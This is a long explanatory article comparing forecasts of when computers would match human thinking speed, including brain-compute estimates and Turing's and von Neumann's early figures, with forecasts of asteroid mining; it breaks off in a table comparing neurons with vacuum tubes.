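# Forecasts of when machines would think at human speed, and of the computing power human-level intelligence needs

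## How computing power and thinking speed are measured

Since 1950, forecasts of when machines would match human thought have often started from hardware. Forecasters estimate how much computing a human brain does, then work out when computers will do as much at an affordable price. The usual target is human-level AI, meaning a machine that can do people's intellectual work about as well as they can. Researchers have never agreed on how much computing the brain does. AI Impacts (2015), a research group that collects evidence about the future of AI, found published estimates from 10¹² (a trillion) to 10²⁸ operations per second. The speed of computers is less uncertain, although their ratings depend to a surprising degree on the test used.

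### FLOP, FLOP/s and MIPS

The standard unit of computation is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two decimal numbers. Floating-point numbers are stored as a set of digits plus an exponent, much as scientific notation writes 6,000 as 6 × 10³. FLOP measure the total arithmetic in a job, and FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measure how fast a machine does it, just as miles measure distance and miles per hour measure speed. Higher speeds are given in gigaflop/s (10⁹ FLOP/s), teraflop/s (10¹²), petaflop/s (10¹⁵) and exaflop/s (10¹⁸).

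One way to rate a machine is to work out on paper its theoretical peak, the speed that no program can exceed. In *Performance of Various Computers Using Standard Linear Equations Software*, the computer scientist Jack Dongarra (2001) does this for the Cray Y-MP/8, a supercomputer released in 1988. Each processor can complete one addition and one multiplication every 6 nanoseconds (billionths of a second), or 333 million FLOP/s, so the machine's eight processors have a combined peak of 2,667 million FLOP/s.

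The alternative is to time a real job. In the Linpack test, which Dongarra's report covers, the computer solves n equations in n unknowns. The operation count is fixed at 2n³/3 + 2n², whatever method the program uses, and the score is that count divided by the elapsed time. For 1,000 equations the count is about 669 million FLOP, so a machine that finishes in one second scores about 669 million FLOP/s.

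A computer's measured speed can be well below its peak speed. Dongarra lists a Pentium 4 workstation with a peak of 1,500 million FLOP/s. It reached 955 million when solving 1,000 equations with hand-tuned code. With 100 equations and unmodified code, it reached 675 million or 483 million, depending on the compiler (the program that translates code for the chip).

The spread is much bigger for modern supercomputers. LineShine, a machine in Shenzhen with a peak of 2.74 exaflop/s, ranks first in the twice-yearly TOP500 (2026) list of supercomputers. It reaches 2.20 exaflop/s on Linpack, 7.92 on a version that allows less precise arithmetic, and only 0.022 on HPCG, a test that spends most of its time fetching data from memory. The highest of these scores is 360 times the lowest.

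Precision is the number of bits (binary digits) a computer uses for each number. Linpack scores are based on 64-bit arithmetic. AI systems usually need only 16 bits or fewer, and many chips do several 16-bit operations in the time of one 64-bit operation. The brain may need even less precision. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith reviews estimates of how precisely the brain stores the strength of a connection between two cells. Most are below 10 bits, and he guesses that 8-bit arithmetic would be adequate. A 64-bit score therefore probably understates a computer's power as a substitute for a brain, by a factor that depends on the chip.

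Older forecasts use MIPS, millions of instructions per second. An instruction is one step of a program, such as multiplying two numbers, fetching a number from memory, comparing two values or jumping to another part of the program. MIPS can't be converted to FLOP/s at a fixed rate, because many instructions do no arithmetic, while on some chips a single instruction performs many multiplications. The roboticist Hans Moravec, in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, counts 1 MIPS as a million operations per second. That seems accurate enough only for comparing figures that differ by many powers of ten.

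Neither unit measures memory, which can be the limiting factor. Carlsmith cites a brain simulation by the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich, who lacked the 10,000 terabytes needed to store the strengths of all the simulated connections. His program had to regenerate the simulated anatomy at every time-step instead. Carlsmith's own estimates assume that memory and internal communication keep up with the arithmetic, and he warns against using them to judge any actual computer.

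### Neurons, synapses and the basic sum

A neuron is a cell that specialises in sending and receiving signals, and the human brain has roughly 100 billion of them. Signals from other neurons mostly arrive at branching extensions called dendrites. When the voltage across the neuron's membrane passes a threshold, the neuron fires, sending a brief electrical pulse, or spike, down a long fibre called the axon to the synapses, the junctions where it meets other cells. A spike that reaches a synapse can release chemicals that cross a narrow gap and raise or lower the next neuron's voltage. The size of this effect is the synapse's weight, which changes with the past activity of both neurons.

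The most common way to estimate the brain's computing power treats each arrival of a spike at a synapse as a small piece of arithmetic:

operations per second = number of synapses × spikes per synapse per second × operations per spike

Carlsmith assumes 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses (1,000 to 10,000 per neuron), each receiving an average of 0.1 to 1 spike per second. He counts one operation per spike, representing the addition of the synapse's weight to the receiving neuron's voltage. Multiplying these figures gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

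Every input can be disputed, perhaps the firing rate most of all. Some authors have used 100 spikes per second. Recordings from living brains mostly show between 0.01 and 10, and even those figures may be too high, because electrodes tend to pick up the busiest cells. The rate can also be checked against the brain's energy use. Carlsmith cites a 2003 calculation by Peter Lennie that an average of 1.8 spikes per second in each neuron would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. AI Impacts' *Neuron firing rates in humans* uses similar reasoning to estimate about 0.16 spikes per second for the average neuron in the cortex, the brain's outer layer. The energy-based estimates seem more reliable than the recordings because they don't depend on which cells the electrodes pick up.

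The number of operations per spike is also uncertain. A spike's effect on the next cell rises and fades over some milliseconds. The engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar allots 40 FLOP to that response alone, while Carlsmith's simple model counts one addition. At the low end, 10¹⁴ synapses at 0.1 spikes per second and one operation per spike give 10¹³ operations per second. With 10¹⁵ synapses, 10 spikes per second and 40 operations per spike, the total is 4 × 10¹⁷. None of the three changes is unreasonable, and together they multiply the estimate by 40,000.

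Published versions differ about as much. In 1996, Robert Freitas assumed 10¹⁰ neurons with 1,000 synapses each, firing ten times a second. This gave 10¹⁴ bits per second, or roughly 10¹² operations per second on 64-bit words. In 1998, Nick Bostrom assumed 10¹¹ neurons with 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals per second and 5 bits per signal, and arrived at 10¹⁷. Carlsmith, who collected these and several other estimates, observes that they use nearly the same method and differ mainly in their inputs. A flaw in the method would affect them all, so agreement between two of them is weak evidence.

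The sum counts no operations for a synapse while no spike arrives. A simulation that updates every synapse each millisecond, whether or not a spike arrives, performs 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ updates per second for the same brain, a thousand to ten thousand times the number of spikes. Carlsmith regards the extra work as an engineering inefficiency and leaves it out.

Even if the calculation is right, it shows only how much computing would be enough to do what the brain does, given the right software. Another way of doing the same tasks might need far less.

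### What "as fast as human thought" can mean

The phrase covers at least three measurements, which can give opposite verdicts on the same machine.

Serial speed is how quickly one step follows another. In an experiment that Carlsmith cites, neurons from human cortex reached at most 338 spikes per second on average and 453 in the shortest bursts. LineShine's processors run at 1.55 billion clock cycles per second, more than three million times faster. A clock cycle is not equivalent to a thought, and a single spike may reflect input from thousands of synapses, but the basic parts of computers have been able to switch faster than neurons for decades.

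The synapse sum estimates the brain's total operations per second. This total is high even though the brain's parts are slow, because roughly a hundred trillion or more synapses work at the same time.

Completion time is how long a piece of mental work takes from start to finish. Carlsmith's examples include writing code to solve a complex software problem within an hour and reviewing a paper submitted to the journal *Nature* within a week. Completion time is probably closest to what most people mean by thinking speed. It also gives the least impressive figures for human performance. Scientific American describes work by Markus Meister and Jieyu Zheng, who gathered nearly a century of studies and found that human cognition runs at around 10 bits per second, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. This doesn't contradict a figure of 10¹⁵ operations per second for the brain,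 because the first figure measures the brain's output and the second measures its internal activity.

Whether the Cray Y-MP/8 of 1988 was faster than a person depends on the measure. Its clock ticked about 167 million times per second, so it beat any neuron on serial speed. In total operations, it fell short of even the low end of the synapse sum by a factor of nearly 4,000. On completion time, the comparison depends on the task. At its peak rate, the Cray could solve 1,000 equations in a quarter of a second, while a person doing one operation every ten seconds, without sleep, would need more than 200 years. But nobody had a program that would let the Cray review a scientific paper in a week, or at all. The prediction that machines will think as fast as people therefore has several meanings, and in the sense of serial speed it had already come true.

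### Running a system, training it, and finding the software

Modern AI systems learn their behaviour from examples, and this training takes far more computation than running the finished system. Training compute is the total FLOP used to produce a system, and running compute is the FLOP/s the finished system needs to operate.

Carlsmith gives the example of ResNet-152, a program that recognises what is in a photograph. It uses about 10¹⁰ FLOP to classify one image, so classifying 30 images a second takes 3 × 10¹¹ FLOP/s. Training it took about 10¹⁹ FLOP, a billion times as much as classifying one image. Carlsmith rates the V100, an AI chip, at about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. Running at that rate throughout, it would classify one image in a ten-thousandth of a second and complete the training in 28 hours. Training takes more computation because the system is run over and over while being adjusted. AlphaGo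 Zero, a DeepMind program that plays the board game Go, learned from 4.9 million games against itself. Today's large models have taken far more training compute than either, and a computer that could comfortably run a human-level system might be far too small to train one.

The synapse sum above estimates only the computing power needed to run a human-level program, not how to create one. LineShine's Linpack score is about five times the sum's high estimate of 4 × 10¹⁷, but the Linpack test only measures how fast a machine solves equations.

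The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a smaller example of the same problem, has 302 neurons and about 7,000 connections, and biologists have had a map of them since 1986. Updating every connection a thousand times per second, at one operation each, would take 7 million operations per second. The 1988 Cray could perform several hundred times that many. Yet Stephen Larson, who works on a project to simulate the worm, told Carlsmith around 2020 that no model captured even half of what its nervous system does. Modelers seem to lack knowledge about the cells more than they lack FLOP/s. Even being able to observe and alter every part of a nervous system may not be enough to understand it. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording had that kind of access to a simulated microprocessor, but when they applied the standard methods of neuroscience, they found structure in the data and no useful account of how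 the chip processes information.

Researchers have long disagreed about how much this matters for forecasting. Moravec recalls that his adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, thought existing computers were already sufficient and that the field needed theoretical breakthroughs equivalent to "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins". Moravec held that computer power set the pace of progress. Training gives his view some support, since it turns computing and data into software that nobody would know how to write by hand. McCarthy's objection still applies, because somebody has to find a training method that works. But a forecaster can use training to estimate part of the software problem in FLOP, which the synapse sum alone does not allow.

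### Computer speeds since the 1970s

The table gives reference points for judging the forecasts. The last column divides speed by price, to show roughly what $1,000 bought.

| Year | Machine | Operations per second | What the figure counts | Per $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1970s | Computers that AI researchers used | 10⁶ | Instructions | – |
| 1988 | Cray Y-MP/8 | 2.7 × 10⁹ | 64-bit FLOP, peak | – |
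| 1998 | Largest experimental supercomputers | A few × 10¹² | Instructions | About 10⁸ |
| 2001 | AMD Athlon desktop processor, 1.2 GHz | 2.4 × 10⁹ | 64-bit FLOP, peak | – |
| 2020 | Fugaku, Japan | 4 × 10¹⁷ | 64-bit FLOP, Linpack | About 4 × 10¹¹ |
| 2020 | Nvidia V100, a single AI chip | 10¹⁴ | 16-bit FLOP, peak | About 10¹³ |
| 2022 | Frontier, United States | 1.35 × 10¹⁸ | 64-bit FLOP, Linpack (score as of 2026) | – |
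| 2026 | LineShine, China | 2.20 × 10¹⁸ | 64-bit FLOP, Linpack | – |

The 1970s entry comes from Moravec's recollection that AI researchers' machines stayed at 1 MIPS for decades, though faster computers existed elsewhere. The 1998 entry comes from *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* (Moravec, 1998), which put the biggest machines at "a few million MIPS" for tens of millions of dollars. The figures for the Cray and the Athlon come from Dongarra. The Athlon, a desktop processor released thirteen years after the Cray, had nine-tenths of its peak speed.

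Carlsmith puts the 2020 prices at about $1 billion for Fugaku and $10,000 for the V100. The V100, a single chip, therefore provides 25 times as much computing power per dollar. This overstates the chip's advantage, because its arithmetic is less precise, its price leaves out the computer it needs, and Fugaku's price also covered six years of development.

LineShine kept first place on the Top500 list in November 2026. The list gained only 27 new machines, the fewest since it began in 1993. Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026) attributes the low number to AI data centres, which now take most of the new hardware and mostly do not appear on the list. The two largest, Colossus 2 and Stargate Abilene, together have the computing power of about 2.1 million Nvidia H100 chips, according to ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the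 Top500* (2026). An H100 does roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, so in theory the two sites can do about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, more than 250 times LineShine's best score at reduced precision.

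## Asteroid mining and human-speed machines: which came first

One forecast holds that people will mine asteroids before anyone builds a computer that matches the speed of human thought. The claim has no known author, but the comparison can still be tested because a few forecasters dated both technologies, or dated one and wrote about the other. Computers have since overtaken people on most measures of speed, and nobody has mined an asteroid.

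### Forecasts that covered both

BT, formerly British Telecom, employed engineers to study future technology, and newspapers often reported their lists of dated predictions. Peter Cochrane and Ian Pearson of BT Laboratories wrote an early list, *200 futures for 2020*, for an engineering journal in January 1995, according to Cerillion's *Back to the Future*. In the *2005 BT Technology Timeline*, Neild and Pearson (2005) dated hundreds of developments, from plaque-eating bacteria in toothpaste to the first crewed mission to Mars. They expected a supercomputer "as fast as human brain" in 2006–2010, a desktop computer of the same speed in 2013–2017, and asteroid mining in the 2040s. This order is the reverse of the one in the anonymous claim, with at least 23 years between the desktop computer and the mine.

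Neild and Pearson did not define the speed of a brain. According to the computer scientists Gordon Bell and Jim Gray (1997, in *Revolution Yet to Happen*), Cochrane had estimated that a brain performs 10¹⁵ operations per second and has ten terabytes of memory. The table uses Cochrane's speed estimate where the outcome depends on the speed of a brain.

| Prediction by Neild and Pearson | Date given | Outcome |
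|---|---|---|
| Supercomputer as fast as human brain | 2006–2010 | Roadrunner, in the United States, reached 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in 2008 |
| Supercomputers faster than 1 exaflop/s | 2011–2015 | Frontier passed this speed in 2022 |
| Private mission to examine an asteroid with a view to mining | 2011–2015 | AstroForge launched one in 2025 and lost contact with it |
| Desktop computer as fast as human brain | 2013–2017 | Desktop graphics cards of 2017 did about 10¹³ FLOP/s in 32-bit arithmetic |
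| Helium-3 mining on the Moon | 2016–2020 | Did not happen |
| Asteroid mining | 2040s | Not yet due |

The supercomputer prediction came true by Cochrane's estimate of the brain's computing power. The desktop prediction missed by a factor of about 100, although a lower estimate would make it correct.

In separate entries, the timeline forecasts that an AI would gain a degree in 2013–2017 and a PhD in the 2020s. Robots would be "physically and mentally superior to humans" in the 2030s, and robots with "strong AI", a term for machines with general intelligence like a person's, would follow in the 2040s. BT's list comes closest to the claim if "matching human thought" means a robot with strong AI, which it places in the same decade as asteroid mining. An appendix of "wild cards", events that could happen at almost any time, gives 2015 as the earliest date for computers that think like humans.

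Neild and Pearson gave no reasons for these entries, which they took from the previous BT timeline, the web, magazines, newsletters and conversations with experts. They meant the list to start workshops, and wrote that they were only calling the events possible. In an e-mail titled *Re: Near-Term Scenarios*, the programmer Hal Finney (1998) regretted that an earlier edition had no discussion or justification, since its dates seemed "implausibly optimistic". He picked out nine medical predictions for 1998 and 2000, including an artificial pancreas and artificial ears, and said he would be surprised if more than one or two came true on time.

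Pearson (2000) explained his general method in *Technology Timeline*, where he argued that anyone who knows how fast many technologies are developing can work out what will be possible and when. This method is workable for forecasting computer speed, which had a long record of steady growth, but much less useful for asteroid mining, which had no record to extrapolate from.

Even the dates for computers moved later. In a *Daily Telegraph* digest of BT's predictions, which MikeRose posted to an e-mail list in *Future Tech* (1997), Pearson expected computers to be more intelligent and creative than people in 2015, "because of advances in processing speed and memory storage", and an artificial brain to follow in 2037. In 2000 he expected machines to catch up with human intelligence overall some time before 2020. By July 2005 the date for computers to become more intelligent than their creators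 was 2031–2035, according to a press summary reproduced as The Kurzweil Library's *Futures Market* (2005). The following month's timeline put the artificial brain in the 2040s. Smaller predictions slipped too. *Re: New Scientist Note*, a sceptical e-mail, noted that Pearson had expected viruses aimed at toys by 2002, and the 2005 edition gives 2006–2010. Adding fast processors together had evidently not produced intelligence on schedule, though Neild and Pearson kept early dates for raw speed.

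The Hudson Institute, an American think tank, expected asteroid mining about twenty years sooner than BT did. It wrote scenarios for NASA in which an imaginary historian looks back from the 2070s. Brown and Kahn (1977) presented them in *Long-Term Prospects for Developments in Space*, and Brown (1985) revised them in *Space Ventures and Society* after Kahn's death. In the optimistic scenario of both editions, factories in orbit get raw materials from the Moon and asteroids, and the asteroid supply is "just beginning to be significant by 2025". In the 1985 edition, spacecraft are moving about 10 million tons of asteroid a year into the region between Earth and the Moon by 2076.

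The section on computers in 2025 gives no date for a machine that equals human thought. Brown's historian reports that the distinction between artificial and human intelligence has become "increasingly blurred", which suggests that asteroid mining and human-speed machines mature together. Brown's reasons for his scenario have more to do with society than with engineering. It needs a declining fear of war, a guaranteed minimum of economic security in nearly every country, and a widespread belief that humanity's destiny lies in space. He considered a separate, moderate scenario more likely than this one and intended it to represent the most likely future.

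Both editions also list "100-Year Projections" for 2076 to 2176, which the historian offers mainly as entertainment. They cover the population living in space, tourism, economic growth, the cost of travel, and how people interact with computers. The last includes direct links between computers and brains that might "greatly speed up thinking processes". Together with the 2025 date for asteroid materials, this resembles the anonymous claim, but it describes faster human thinking rather than computers that think at human speed.

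Mike Liebhold of the Institute for the Future, a forecasting group, looked only ten years ahead. In a 2010 interview for Popular Science's *2020 Vision*, he correctly ruled out both mining minerals in space and uploading human minds to machines by 2020. He didn't predict whether space mining or human-speed machines would come first, and uploading a mind is far harder than matching its speed. Liebhold worked from what he called signals, developments already visible in the world. He gave his reasoning for some forecasts, such as economies of scale for the spread of smartphones, but not for space mining. He also said that 2020 was simply an easy date for an editor or writer to use.

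An older timeline, at the end of Arthur C. Clarke's early 1960s book *Profiles of the Future*, comes closer to the claim. An extract posted online by tinerj, a member of an aviation forum, puts the first planetary landings in 1980, interstellar probes in 2020, and machine intelligence exceeding ours in 2080. The extract has no entry for asteroid mining, so it can't establish the order. But somebody who expected space travel to advance that quickly could easily have expected asteroid mines before thinking machines.

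Combining forecasts can also produce something like the claim. Bell and Gray thought computers could reach Cochrane's figures for the brain by 2047 if trends continued, perhaps as assistants worn on the body. That is close to BT's date for asteroid mining. The two forecasts describe different machines, though, since BT's supercomputer could fill a hall.

### Checking two predictions about computers

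In the 1985 Hudson scenario, commercial computers in 2025 have a "figure of merit" about a billion times that of 1976. Brown explains in a footnote that the measure depends on what the computer is for, but would generally combine processing speed, memory capacity, access time, data transfer rate, weight, volume, reliability and cost. He gives no formula, so the prediction can't be scored exactly.

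Speed per dollar covers two of the most important items. The Cray-1, the leading supercomputer of 1976, had a peak speed of 160 million FLOP/s and cost around $8 million, which is 20 FLOP/s per dollar. By Carlsmith's figures, the V100 chip performs 10¹⁴ FLOP/s and costs $10,000, which is 10¹⁰ FLOP/s per dollar. This is 500 million times the Cray-1's figure, without adjusting for inflation, and V100s were on sale years before 2025.

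The comparison favours the V100, because its figure is for 16-bit arithmetic and the Cray's is for 64-bit. In 64-bit arithmetic the V100 is more than ten times slower, and the improvement falls to about 40 million. But the Cray weighed about five tons, and a measure that also counted savings in weight and volume would put the gain far beyond a thousand million. Brown's number was about right for speed per dollar in the arithmetic AI uses, but much too high or much too low on other reasonable versions of his measure.

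The 1977 edition has the figure of merit rising by only "a thousand times" over the same period, or one doubling every five years. Computers were already improving much faster than that. The later edition's thousand million means a doubling roughly every 20 months. The earlier number may have been a misprint, in which case the two editions made much the same prediction. If it wasn't, the forecast for computers changed by a factor of a million in eight years, while the sentence about asteroids barely changed.

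The scenario's longer-range timing was less accurate. Brown's historian says that by 2076 each individual has more computer power than the entire world had in 1976. A single H100, at about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, equals some six million Cray-1s, far more than all the computers of 1976 combined. Anyone who can rent one chip has therefore reached that milestone around fifty years early.

In his best-known comparison of a computer with a brain, Pearson said the PlayStation 3 was 35 times as powerful as its predecessor and "one percent as powerful as a human brain". He made the comparison in May 2005, days after Sony announced the console, in an interview reported in AFP's *Death Could Be Averted By 'Downloaded Brains', British Futurologist Says* (2005). He was probably using Sony's ratings for the main processors, since 218 gigaflop/s for the PlayStation 3 is 35 times the 6.2 gigaflop/s for the PlayStation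 2. If 218 gigaflop/s is 1% of a brain, a whole brain does about 2.2 × 10¹³ FLOP/s.

Sony also advertised a total of 2 teraflop/s for the console, most of it from the graphics chip. Using that figure, the brain's computing power would be 2 × 10¹⁴ flop/s. Both results fall within the range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ from Carlsmith's synapse calculation and below Cochrane's 10¹⁵.

If each generation had been 35 times as powerful as the last, the PlayStation 4 would have had about a third of a brain's power and the PlayStation 5 about twelve times a brain's power. The real PlayStation 5, released in 2020, has a graphics chip rated at 10.3 teraflop/s in 32-bit arithmetic, which is 47% of the lower brain figure and 5% of the higher one. The chip runs twice as fast in 16-bit arithmetic, almost matching the lower figure. By Cochrane's estimate, the PlayStation 5 has about 1% of a brain's power, the same share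 Pearson had given the PlayStation 3 fifteen years before.

The lower figure also conflicts with BT's timeline. Japan's Earth Simulator, a supercomputer built to model the climate, exceeded 2.2 × 10¹³ FLOP/s on the Linpack test in 2002. If the brain were that slow, the "supercomputer as fast as human brain" that Neild and Pearson forecast for 2006–2010 would already have existed for three years when they made the forecast. Their dates make more sense if the brain runs at around 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Pearson's 1% was probably a rough illustration and isn't very reliable as an estimate.

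He still drew large conclusions from such comparisons. In the same interview he said that a conscious computer with superhuman intelligence was possible before 2020, and that rich people might download their minds into machines by 2050. He said computing was advancing fast enough for the second forecast to be taken seriously. But a console that did as many operations as a brain would still need a program to make it think, which the games industry was not writing.

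### How far asteroid mining has got

Mining means extracting material in useful quantities, either to sell or to use in space. Government missions have returned only small samples from asteroids. Japan's Hayabusa brought back microscopic grains in 2010, and its Hayabusa2 returned 5.4 grams from the asteroid Ryugu in 2020. NASA's OSIRIS-REx returned 121.6 grams from Bennu in 2023.

These missions showed that a spacecraft can collect material from the surface of a small asteroid and deliver it to Earth, but only science could justify the cost. OSIRIS-REx cost more than $1 billion, or over $8 million per gram returned, whereas gold and platinum sell for at most a few hundred dollars a gram. Researchers want the samples because they preserve material from the early solar system, and a few grams are enough to study. A miner would have to collect many tons, using equipment that nobody has yet operated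 on an asteroid.

Two companies set out to mine asteroids, but neither sent anything to one. Planetary Resources, which announced its plans in 2012 with backing from several technology billionaires, launched small test satellites into Earth orbit. It ran short of money, and the blockchain company ConsenSys bought it in 2018. Deep Space Industries, founded at about the same time, turned to making spacecraft propulsion systems before Bradford Space bought it at the start of 2019.

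AstroForge, a Californian company founded in 2022, hopes to mine platinum and related metals. It launched a small satellite in 2023 to test refining in orbit but had trouble communicating with it and did not complete the demonstration. Its second spacecraft, Odin, launched in February 2025 to photograph a near-Earth asteroid that the company thought might be metallic, but AstroForge lost contact with it soon afterward. The company had already announced a third craft, Vestri, to land on an asteroid.

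Odin was a private mission to examine an asteroid for mining, which Neild and Pearson had forecast for 2011–2015. It came at least ten years late and failed. Brown forecast a significant supply of asteroid material for 2025, but no company is known to have collected any. BT's date has not yet passed.

### Words per minute and the order of arrival

If thinking speed means serial speed, the claim was wrong before anyone made a serious plan to mine an asteroid, because computer components have switched faster than neurons for decades. If it means total operations per second, the date depends on the estimate of the brain. Computers reached the PlayStation-derived estimate of 2.2 × 10¹³ operations per second in 2002 and Cochrane's 10¹⁵ in 2008. Fugaku reached 4 × 10¹⁷, the high result of the synapse sum, in 2020. Published estimates run as high as 10²⁸, and by the highest of these no machine has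 caught up. But most of the estimates forecasters have used are well below the speed of current supercomputers.

Completion time is harder to judge because it varies with the task. Language offers the most direct comparison. An adult reads English silently at roughly 240 words a minute, speaks at about 150 and types at about 50. Language models produce text in tokens, short words or pieces of words that average about three-quarters of an English word. A model that generates 50 tokens a second, an ordinary speed for a commercial service, therefore writes about 2,250 words a minute. That is about 45 times as fast as an adult types, 15 times as fast as an adult speaks and 9 times as fast as an adult reads.

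Models take in text faster still, because they can process many tokens of a document at once. A person needs about seven hours to read a 100,000-word book. A model whose context window can hold the whole book can usually begin answering questions about it within a few minutes.

Output speed alone is little evidence of thinking speed, since line printers in the 1960s printed hundreds of lines a minute without thinking. The rate matters for language models because they compose the text as they produce it, and much of it is useful. Some models write out a long chain of intermediate reasoning before they answer. If that takes 20,000 tokens at 50 tokens a second, the reader waits nearly seven minutes, and a person who knows the subject might well have replied sooner. Checking and correcting the answer takes more time. A model can therefore finish one job much faster than a person but take longer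 on another.

Machines now do many ordinary reading and writing jobs faster than people can, including summaries, translations and first drafts. By that standard, human-speed machines came before asteroid mining. The forecast that mining would come first can still prove right only if thinking at human speed means doing every kind of intellectual work at least as fast as a person, which is the standard closest to human-level AI. Neither that nor asteroid mining has clearly been achieved. Mining now seems unlikely to come first, though, because AI has hundreds of millions of users and asteroid mining has yet to deliver anything.

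The definition of mining can also change which came first. Hayabusa brought asteroid material to Earth in 2010, more than a decade before large numbers of people had a computer that could write them an essay. Counting sample return as mining would therefore put mining first, but the grains amounted to far less than a gram, which is too little to call mining.

### Launch costs, customers and chip prices

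Forecasters often got computer hardware roughly right but wrongly assumed that intelligence would come with it. They also got the basic engineering of visiting an asteroid about right, but misjudged whether anybody would pay for a mine.

The 1977 Hudson scenario illustrates the second mistake. In its table of milestones, the United States launches a spacecraft to sample an asteroid in 1994, and 275 people are living on the Moon in 2000. Japan launched such a mission, Hayabusa, in 2003, only nine years after the forecast date. Scientific missions could run close to schedule because a government only had to pay for each one once. Brown and Kahn's industry depended on thousands of people living and working in space, which never happened.

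High launch costs are the usual explanation for the lack of asteroid mining, and they matter, but the scenario's assumption about them was not wildly wrong. Brown's historian puts the price of reaching low Earth orbit in 2076 at about $8 per pound in 1975 dollars, a fifth of the price in 2025. That implies a 2025 price of $40 per pound, or somewhat over $500 per kilogram in today's money. SpaceX advertises its Falcon 9 rocket at around $70 million for a maximum of 22.8 tonnes, which is roughly $3,000 per kilogram, about six times the scenario's price. The comparison is loose, because Brown's figure was for vehicles carrying passengers and Falcon 9's is for cargo. Still, the scenario was much further off about the supply from asteroids, which is zero.

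Demand for asteroid material was further off. In the 1985 version, 1,400 colonists are living on the Moon by 2025, tourists are making 100,000 trips into space a year, and engineers are working on an orbiting colony for 2,020 inhabitants. These people and their factories need metal, water and fuel, and using material already in space saves the cost of lifting it from Earth. Without these customers, an asteroid miner has to compete with ordinary mines for customers on Earth. A large shipment of precious metals, which look like the best product because they are worth so much per kilogram, would push down the price that made the mission attractive.

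Chip makers never faced a gap like this between the first investment and the first sale. People bought each generation of chips for what it could already do, and their money paid for the next. Neild and Pearson remarked that the PlayStation 3 and Xbox 360 had the processing power of supercomputers from ten years before, yet people used them for entertainment. The graphics chips designed to give those buyers better pictures also turned out to suit the arithmetic of neural networks, so AI researchers got cheap hardware from an industry that had grown up serving other customers.

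Asteroid mining has no early product like the games console to bring in revenue during development. Investors have to pay for prospecting, extraction, refining and transport before they have anything to sell or know whether the business works. Cheaper rockets would lower those costs, but only part of the saving would help the miner, because customers in orbit could also buy water and metal from Earth more cheaply.

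## The first estimates: Turing, von Neumann and the 1972 survey

Between 1950 and the early 1970s, the earliest forecasters compared the brain with a small number of room-sized computers, usually in a page or less of arithmetic. They had no long record of falling chip prices to extrapolate. They already believed that electronic parts were faster than nerve cells, and expected the difficulty to be memory, getting enough parts to work at the same time, or writing the program.

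### Turing's billion bits

The British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) thought the question "Can machines think?" too vague to discuss, so in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* he replaced it with the imitation game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Turing predicted that in about fifty years a computer would play well enough that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of choosing correctly after five minutes.

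Turing also estimated how much memory such a machine would need. Estimates of the brain's storage ran from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ bits, and he leaned towards the low end. He guessed that the brain uses most of its storage to retain visual impressions and very little for the higher kinds of thinking. He would be surprised if the game required more than 10⁹ bits, "at any rate against a blind man". That is about half of the eleventh edition of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, which he put at 2 × 10⁹ bits.

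The Manchester computer he used held about 165,000 bits, nearly all of them on magnetic tracks, so his figure was 6,000 times as large. IBM's 2314 disk unit, announced in 1965, already exceeded his figure, with about 1.9 × 10⁹ bits. Fast electronic memory took longer to reach it. The Cray-1 of 1976 had 6.4 × 10⁷ bits, and the Cray-2 of 1985 had 1.7 × 10¹⁰. By 2000, the year his prediction was for, an ordinary desktop computer with 128 megabytes of memory had just over 10⁹ bits, but nobody had a program that could play the game to Turing's standard.

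Such a program took about another quarter of a century to arrive. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported an experiment with five-minute, three-way typed conversations. Interrogators took GPT-4.5, an OpenAI language model instructed to adopt a human persona, for the human 73% of the time. Turing's prediction required only 30%. GPT-4.5 probably used far more storage than he expected. OpenAI has not published its size, but the company's GPT-3 of 2020 had 175 billion adjustable numbers, which take up 2.8 × 10¹² bits at 16 bits each. That is 2,800 times Turing's figure for the game, though well inside the range he quoted for the whole brain. His estimate was probably too low for the method that worked, but the result doesn't refute it, because a smaller program might also succeed.

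Turing thought that machines were probably already fast enough. Their counterparts to nerve cells worked about a thousand times faster than the cells themselves, which he treated as a margin of safety. But this compares only serial speed. The Manchester machine ran only a few hundred instructions a second, far below even the low end of the synapse-based estimate of total operations. Moravec later blamed this kind of shortage for AI's slow progress.

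For Turing the problem was "mainly one of programming", and he estimated the labour. He produced about a thousand digits of program a day, and thought that some sixty workers might finish the job in fifty years:

1,000 digits × 365 days × 50 years × 60 workers ≈ 1.1 × 10⁹ digits

If the digits are binary, this is very close to the 10⁹ bits of storage. His programmers would be filling the whole memory by hand, a job that would have taken Turing about 3,000 years alone. They would have to work with no days off and, as he put it, with nothing going into the wastepaper basket.

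However, the calculation doesn't support Turing's date, because he assumed the fifty years and solved for the number of workers. By the same reasoning, six hundred workers would finish in five years. Turing admitted that he had no very convincing positive arguments for his views.

He also thought a faster method was desirable, and proposed writing a program to simulate a child's mind and then educating it. The education might take about as much work as a human child's. Finding a good child program would take trial and error, which Turing compared to evolution, though he hoped an experimenter could go faster by guessing which changes would help. Seventy years later, forecasters who worked from training compute tried to quantify both a child's learning and evolution.

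### Von Neumann's neurons and vacuum tubes

John von Neumann, a mathematician who helped design the first stored-program computers, compared the brain with a computer part by part. He died in 1957 before finishing the work, which appeared the next year as *The Computer and the Brain*. He did not predict when machines would think, but he set out quantities that later forecasters would need.

| | Neuron | Vacuum tube or transistor | Von Neumann's ratio |
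|---|---|---|---|
| Time to respond and recover | About 0.015 seconds | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁷ seconds | Machine ahead by 10⁴ to 10⁵ |
| Volume per part | About 10⁻⁷ cm³ | 10 to 100 cm³ | Brain ahead by 10⁸ to 10⁹ |
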